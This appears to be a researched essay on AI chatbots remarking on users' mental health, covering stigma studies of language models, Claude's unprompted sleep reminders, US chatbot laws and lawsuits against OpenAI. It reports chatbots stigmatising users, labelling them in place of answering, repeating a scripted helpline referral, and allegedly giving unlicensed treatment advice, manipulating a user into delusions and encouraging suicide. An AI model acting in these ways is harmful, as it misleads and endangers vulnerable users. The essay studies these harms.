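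If people apply the same ideas to themselves, a label from a chatbot could lead the student to see a doctor but also to believe that she can't do much about her problem. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, an Australian study, supports the first effect but not the second. People who attached the word "depression" to mild cases were more likely to say they would see a professional or take medication, and no less likely to plan to help themselves. But the survey recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did, and people who favour doctors may also favour medical words.

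An older theory, the labelling theory of mental illness, predicts more serious harm. According to *Label matters*, it holds that people who are called mentally ill adopt that role and build a lasting identity around it. Many researchers have criticised the theory. A single remark from a chatbot seems unlikely to have this effect, though a chatbot with a memory could repeat it for months.

### Stigma in language models

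A diagnostic label does more harm if the chatbot applying it is also biased against people with that condition. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by giving them descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asking questions from a US survey, such as whether the model would want the person as a neighbour. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 percent of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75 percent of the time. The models generally showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none towards ordinary troubles.

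A chatbot has no neighbours, so it is unclear what its answers to questions about neighbours mean. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not match how a model treats users. The models they tested are also old now.

The reassuring result about ordinary troubles has not held up well. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, repeated the exercise with newer models and examined the reasoning each model wrote before answering. They found many passages that treated being sometimes worried, a little sad or short of sleep as symptoms. Telling a model to act as an expert therapist made this worse, though it usually improves the model's final answers.

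Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 18 stigmatising passages about ordinary troubles, compared with 40 to 58 for each of the other models in the main comparison. But Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge. Its marks agreed closely with human marks on 100 examples, though a judge from another company would have been more convincing. One question also asked how likely the person was to have a mental illness, which encourages a model to look for one. The finding still matters for screening, because most of the people a detector flags by mistake have ordinary troubles like these.

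### Remarks nobody asked for

A chatbot that comments on someone's mental health without being asked can make them feel ashamed. The Therapist character's taunts show how bad such a comment can be, but a polite one can hurt too. The man came for help with an email, and a stranger's doubts about his sanity may humiliate him even if nobody else reads them.

A chatbot can also label a user instead of answering him. If his derivation is sound, "this sounds like mania" doesn't address it, and he can't refute the label with mathematics. In a related example from *MHSafeEval* (2026), a simulated counsellor described a client's experience as "a tendency toward self-focused thinking". Experts rated this as worse than changing the subject, because it turned a dismissal into something close to a diagnosis. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots respond with a label when a user's ideas are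 good.

The evidence that users lose trust, or hide things in later chats, comes from their own accounts. Users complained about the long conversation reminder when Claude turned cold. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a person in crisis described getting frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The person went to sleep without calling. Someone with that experience might plausibly say less next time, but a complaint about one conversation doesn't show how the user behaved in later ones.

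Evidence for the benefits is no stronger. A rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that GPT-5 "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses", which suggests that a chatbot can interrupt a delusion, at least in a test. The research on labels suggests that a remark might lead someone to see a doctor sooner. Neither shows that a chatbot's remark helped a real person recover sooner. Still, the possible benefit to someone in early mania is much larger than the harm of embarrassing someone who is well, so the lack of proof is a reason to word the remark carefully rather than to forbid it.

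### "Go to sleep"

In May 2026, users' reactions to Claude telling them to sleep showed how readily people see a mind behind a harmless remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to rest, sometimes repeatedly. One user was told, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Some users found the reminders thoughtful, while others found them annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user regularly got them at about 8:30 a.m.

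The cause of the reminders remained unsettled. Users guessed that Anthropic had added them to protect users' wellbeing or to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both unlikely, since Claude has no information about how much someone uses it and Anthropic had just arranged for more computing power. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases common in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested a hidden instruction, or a habit of ending conversations when they near the limit of what the model can process. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models.

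McAllister's phrase also describes a person. Liphardt said he was continually surprised at how quickly people "project life into" these models. A user who finds the reminder thoughtful assumes that Claude noticed he was tired. But if Claude sends the same reminder to someone who has just had breakfast, the reminder is not evidence that Claude noticed anything.

This is bad for the man with the email, because advice to sleep is what he most needs. If Claude has told him to go to bed every evening since March, he has good reason to ignore it tonight. A remark that mentions his three hours of sleep a night would be harder to mistake for a habit.

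### Two wordings for the same man

Suppose the chatbot has decided to say something. It could write either of these:

- "What you describe sounds like a manic episode. Please see a psychiatrist."
- "You've slept three hours a night this week, and you want this to reach forty professors before breakfast. Do you feel rested? Would anything be lost if it went out at noon?"

Chatbots often choose something like the first. In *Please Reach Out*, a rater checked replies from eight models, most of them small, to statements about mood and anxiety, a quarter of which described no symptom. On average, 23.5 percent of the replies suggested that the user might have a clinical condition. The rate ranged from 7.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

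The first wording is clear, and a diagnosis may make treatment seem more necessary to him. But if he is well, it insults him without evidence. Even advising him to see a psychiatrist is a judgement. The experts in *MHSafeEval* rated recommending "a full psychiatric evaluation" on thin evidence as more severe than speculating about a disorder.

The second wording relies on facts that he supplied and can correct. Showing people their own behaviour also helped change minds in the ASPECT study. The question about feeling rested helps tell mania from ordinary tiredness. The wording fits the clinical guidance for psychosis summarised in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which is to acknowledge the person's distress, ask how the belief affects them, and neither confront them bluntly nor play along. But he can still reply that he has never felt better and press send. The chatbot would then have to be more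 direct and tell him that feeling rested on so little sleep is itself a reason to see a doctor soon.

The second wording seems better as an opening, but no one appears to have tested the two on real users. A company could compare them by giving each wording to a random half of the users it flags, with their consent to a later survey. It would need to find out who slept, who saw a doctor and who stopped confiding in the chatbot. It should count the results separately for people who turn out to be well, since they would probably be the large majority.

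## What the law forbids and what it requires

A company whose chatbot names mania in a reply also takes on legal risks that it would mostly avoid if the chatbot asked about sleep instead. American states restrict who may offer therapy or pose as a clinician, and about a dozen also require some chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. These rules seldom conflict, because the restrictions cover diagnosis and treatment while the duties cover detecting risk. But a chatbot can overstep in one reply and miss a danger in the next, and people have sued OpenAI over both kinds of failure.

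### The Illinois law on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the strictest of the rules discussed here. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

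The Act also lists four things that AI may not do, the last of which is to "detect emotions or mental states". The list binds only licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, and National Law Review reads it the same way. Without that limit, the phrase would seem to forbid much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have built. Taken literally, the Act forbids a psychologist in Chicago to let software look for despair in her clients' messages, but allows a company that sells a chatbot for writing emails to look for it in all its users' messages. This is odd, because the psychologist could follow up a flag in person and the company usually can't.

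The general ban on unlicensed therapy does bind companies, but it is hard to apply the word "diagnose" to chatbots. Telling a user that he seems manic may count as diagnosing him, but it is less clear that one such remark in a chat about physics makes the chatbot a service provided to diagnose people. The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a chatbot company would probably rely on this exemption. The company's opponents could reply that an answer written for one person about his own week is not much like public self-help material.

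Other states have narrower rules about false credentials. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, California's AB 489 prohibits AI companies from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides a system's output. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026. Neither rule stops a chatbot from telling the man with the email that he may be manic, as long as it doesn't present itself as a licensed professional.

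These rules are better suited to Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. The company forbids characters that give medical advice, but the Consumer Federation of America easily found some. It tested five therapist characters, and two eventually supported a test user's wish to come off antidepressants and wrote the user a personal plan for doing so. One of them encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

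### Duties to respond to suicidal thoughts

Two laws from 2025 require companies to respond to danger. One is part of *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, and the other is California's *Senate Bill No. 243*.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations |
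| Exempt work tools | Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help |
| Main duty | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services | Keep and publish a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
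| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

ChatGPT and Claude probably fall under California's law, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do and people use them for far more than work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns that the law may cover chatbots not designed solely for companionship. New York's definition depends on design and marketing, so a company can more easily argue that its general-purpose chatbot is a work tool.

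As a side effect, New York's definition also gives companies that want to stay outside the law a small reason not to ask how a user is doing. A chatbot that asks the man how he has been sleeping, when he only wanted an email, comes closer to asking the unprompted questions about emotions that the definition covers. This reason is weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already refer users to crisis services, but it may matter more to a small developer.

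Neither law sets a minimum accuracy. California's comes closest, requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from the reports. The number of referrals doesn't show how many were warranted or how many people the software missed, and false alarms would increase it.

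Other states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by midyear, all of which require a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). None of the duties MultiState describes covers mania or delusions, so they would not apply to the man with the physics theory.

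California went further for minors in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could be liable for failing to act. OpenAI supported the law.

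Much depends on how sure a company must be before it has "detected" a threat. If companies risk liability for staying silent but not for alerting a parent needlessly, they will tend to send more alerts, including mistaken ones.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that in autumn 2026 a man accused OpenAI of breaking California law because ChatGPT advised him on treatment for his mental health struggles. His accusation is very close to the critics' complaint.

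Similar suits concern physical illness. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, accused OpenAI of negligence and practising medicine without authority. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, he claims that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but later offered diagnoses and specific drugs, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. He says this delayed treatment for a blood clot in his lungs that nearly killed him. In another case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

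OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and has described it as meant "to support, not replace, medical care". Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes that phrase against the company. All these suits date from July 2026 or later, so the courts have had little time to rule on them.

The plaintiffs mostly complain about advice on treatment. Winters also objects to the diagnoses, but he says the chatbot harmed him by keeping him away from a doctor. These cases therefore provide little evidence about the risk of a chatbot that notices that someone is sleeping too little and urges him to see a doctor. They would be more relevant if the chatbot told him to stop taking his steroid tablets.

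### Lawsuits over failing to act

In the larger group of cases, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring danger or making it worse. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and become his "suicide coach". Seven more suits followed that November, including one from Allan Brooks, who claims that ChatGPT was a "resource tool" for him for more than two years before it manipulated him into delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

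Later plaintiffs make related claims. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the case of Michael Lines, who had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder and medicines. He alleges that it used this information to deepen his engagement during a crisis and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One is from the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two are from people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

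Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT has also sued, and that she alleges OpenAI knew he was dangerous. The company responded that it had kept improving ChatGPT's training "to recognize and respond to signs of mental or emotional distress". This statement may help show that OpenAI took care, but it could also make it harder for the company to argue in a later case that ChatGPT is not meant to recognise distress.

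Many of these cases are now coordinated in one proceeding in San Francisco. Brooks's suit joined it on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law, which expects its three October suits to follow. Coordinating the cases does not mean that the court has accepted any of the claims. An earlier case against Character.AI gives some indication of how judges may respond. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in that case let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

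Brooks's legal claims, which include defective design and failure to warn, treat ChatGPT as a defective product rather than an incompetent clinician. A court could accept them without deciding that OpenAI had a duty to assess his mental health, because the alleged defect is in what the chatbot wrote. Lines's case doesn't depend on a missed diagnosis either, because he had supplied the diagnosis himself. Defenders of assessment can cite the lawsuits to show that ignoring danger is harmful, but a company could prevent some of the alleged harm just by making its chatbot less agreeable.

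### Medical devices and professional advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. An app marketed to help people relax is usually a general wellness product, while one marketed to treat an anxiety disorder is a device.

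Whether software counts as a medical device depends more on what its maker intends it for than on what it can do, and regulators infer that intention largely from the maker's claims. A chatbot sold for writing emails can therefore stay outside the device rules even if it sometimes names a disorder. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT could detect mania, that would be evidence that the company intended it to diagnose.

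The FDA has not settled how this applies to chatbots that discuss mental health. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee is considering whether mental-health tools based on generative AI count as devices. The committee can only advise, so the FDA would still have to decide what to do.

The American Psychological Association gives users more definite advice. In a health advisory quoted by the Consumer Federation of America, it tells them not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. The advice has no legal force, and it concerns treatment. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user a helpline number, or suggests that a user who can't sleep see a doctor, is directing people to the care the association wants them to have.

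### One message under these rules

Suppose the man with the physics theory, an adult, writes: "Three hours a night all week and I've never felt better. If these professors ignore me I may as well be dead. Make the email shorter." He could be in danger or exaggerating. The table shows the company's legal position for each of these replies by its chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | Is it required? | Main legal risk |
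|---|---|---|
| Offers a crisis line | In California, if he has expressed suicidal thoughts; in New York, if the chatbot is also a companion | Very little |
| Asks whether he means it | Not expressly | Very little |
| Says that three hours is very little sleep | No | Very little |
| Tells him he is having a manic episode | No | A claim in Illinois that it has diagnosed him |
| Tells him to start or stop a medicine | No | A suit like those over treatment advice |
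| Shortens the email and ignores the rest | No | A breach of the duty to refer him, or a suit if he comes to harm |

The company is allowed to offer a crisis line anywhere. The Illinois Act classes finding resources and referrals for clients as "supplementary support", which it separates from therapeutic communication. California requires the offer if "I may as well be dead" expresses suicidal thoughts, but not if it expresses only annoyance. A cautious company would make the offer either way, because a missing referral could lead to a lawsuit. If the law requires a referral, asking the user what he meant does not replace it.

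Mentioning mania to the man is riskier, and no duty to refer him requires the chatbot to do so. If he is well, he could complain to the Illinois regulator, which would have to decide whether one sentence amounts to providing therapy. Fines depend partly on the degree of harm, so a mildly insulting remark might lead to only a small fine. The risk grows if the chatbot makes such remarks to thousands of people, because the Act sets the maximum fine per violation.

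His age would also change the company's duties. If he were 15 and lived in California, the September law could require an alert to his parents. A company that sells one chatbot across the country has to know where its users live and how old they are, or give everyone the response that the strictest state requires.

### What a disclaimer changes

Anthropic says it does not intend Claude to diagnose anyone. Such a statement matters a good deal under the device rules, because they depend on intention. It also helps a company argue that it isn't offering therapy in Illinois, although the Act there bans providing therapy as well as advertising it. It does not affect the duty to refer suicidal users in California, because the law there defines a chatbot by what it can do.

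A disclaimer could help a company defend itself against a claim that it failed to warn users, but not much against a claim that the product was badly designed. Winters's case may test this. He alleges, according to ArentFox Schiff, that the safety disclaimers "faded" the longer he used ChatGPT. If he is right, he saw the warning when he was asking general questions but had stopped seeing it by the time he was deciding whether to go to hospital. A user who has received a diagnosis and a list of drugs can also reasonably argue that a general warning should not outweigh such specific advice.

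A disclaimer is more convincing when the chatbot behaves as the disclaimer says it will. Anthropic has told Claude not to diagnose anyone, so a reply that discusses only the man's sleep and suggests a doctor is consistent with the company's public statement. If Claude tells him that he is manic, his lawyer can point out that the reply contradicts that statement.
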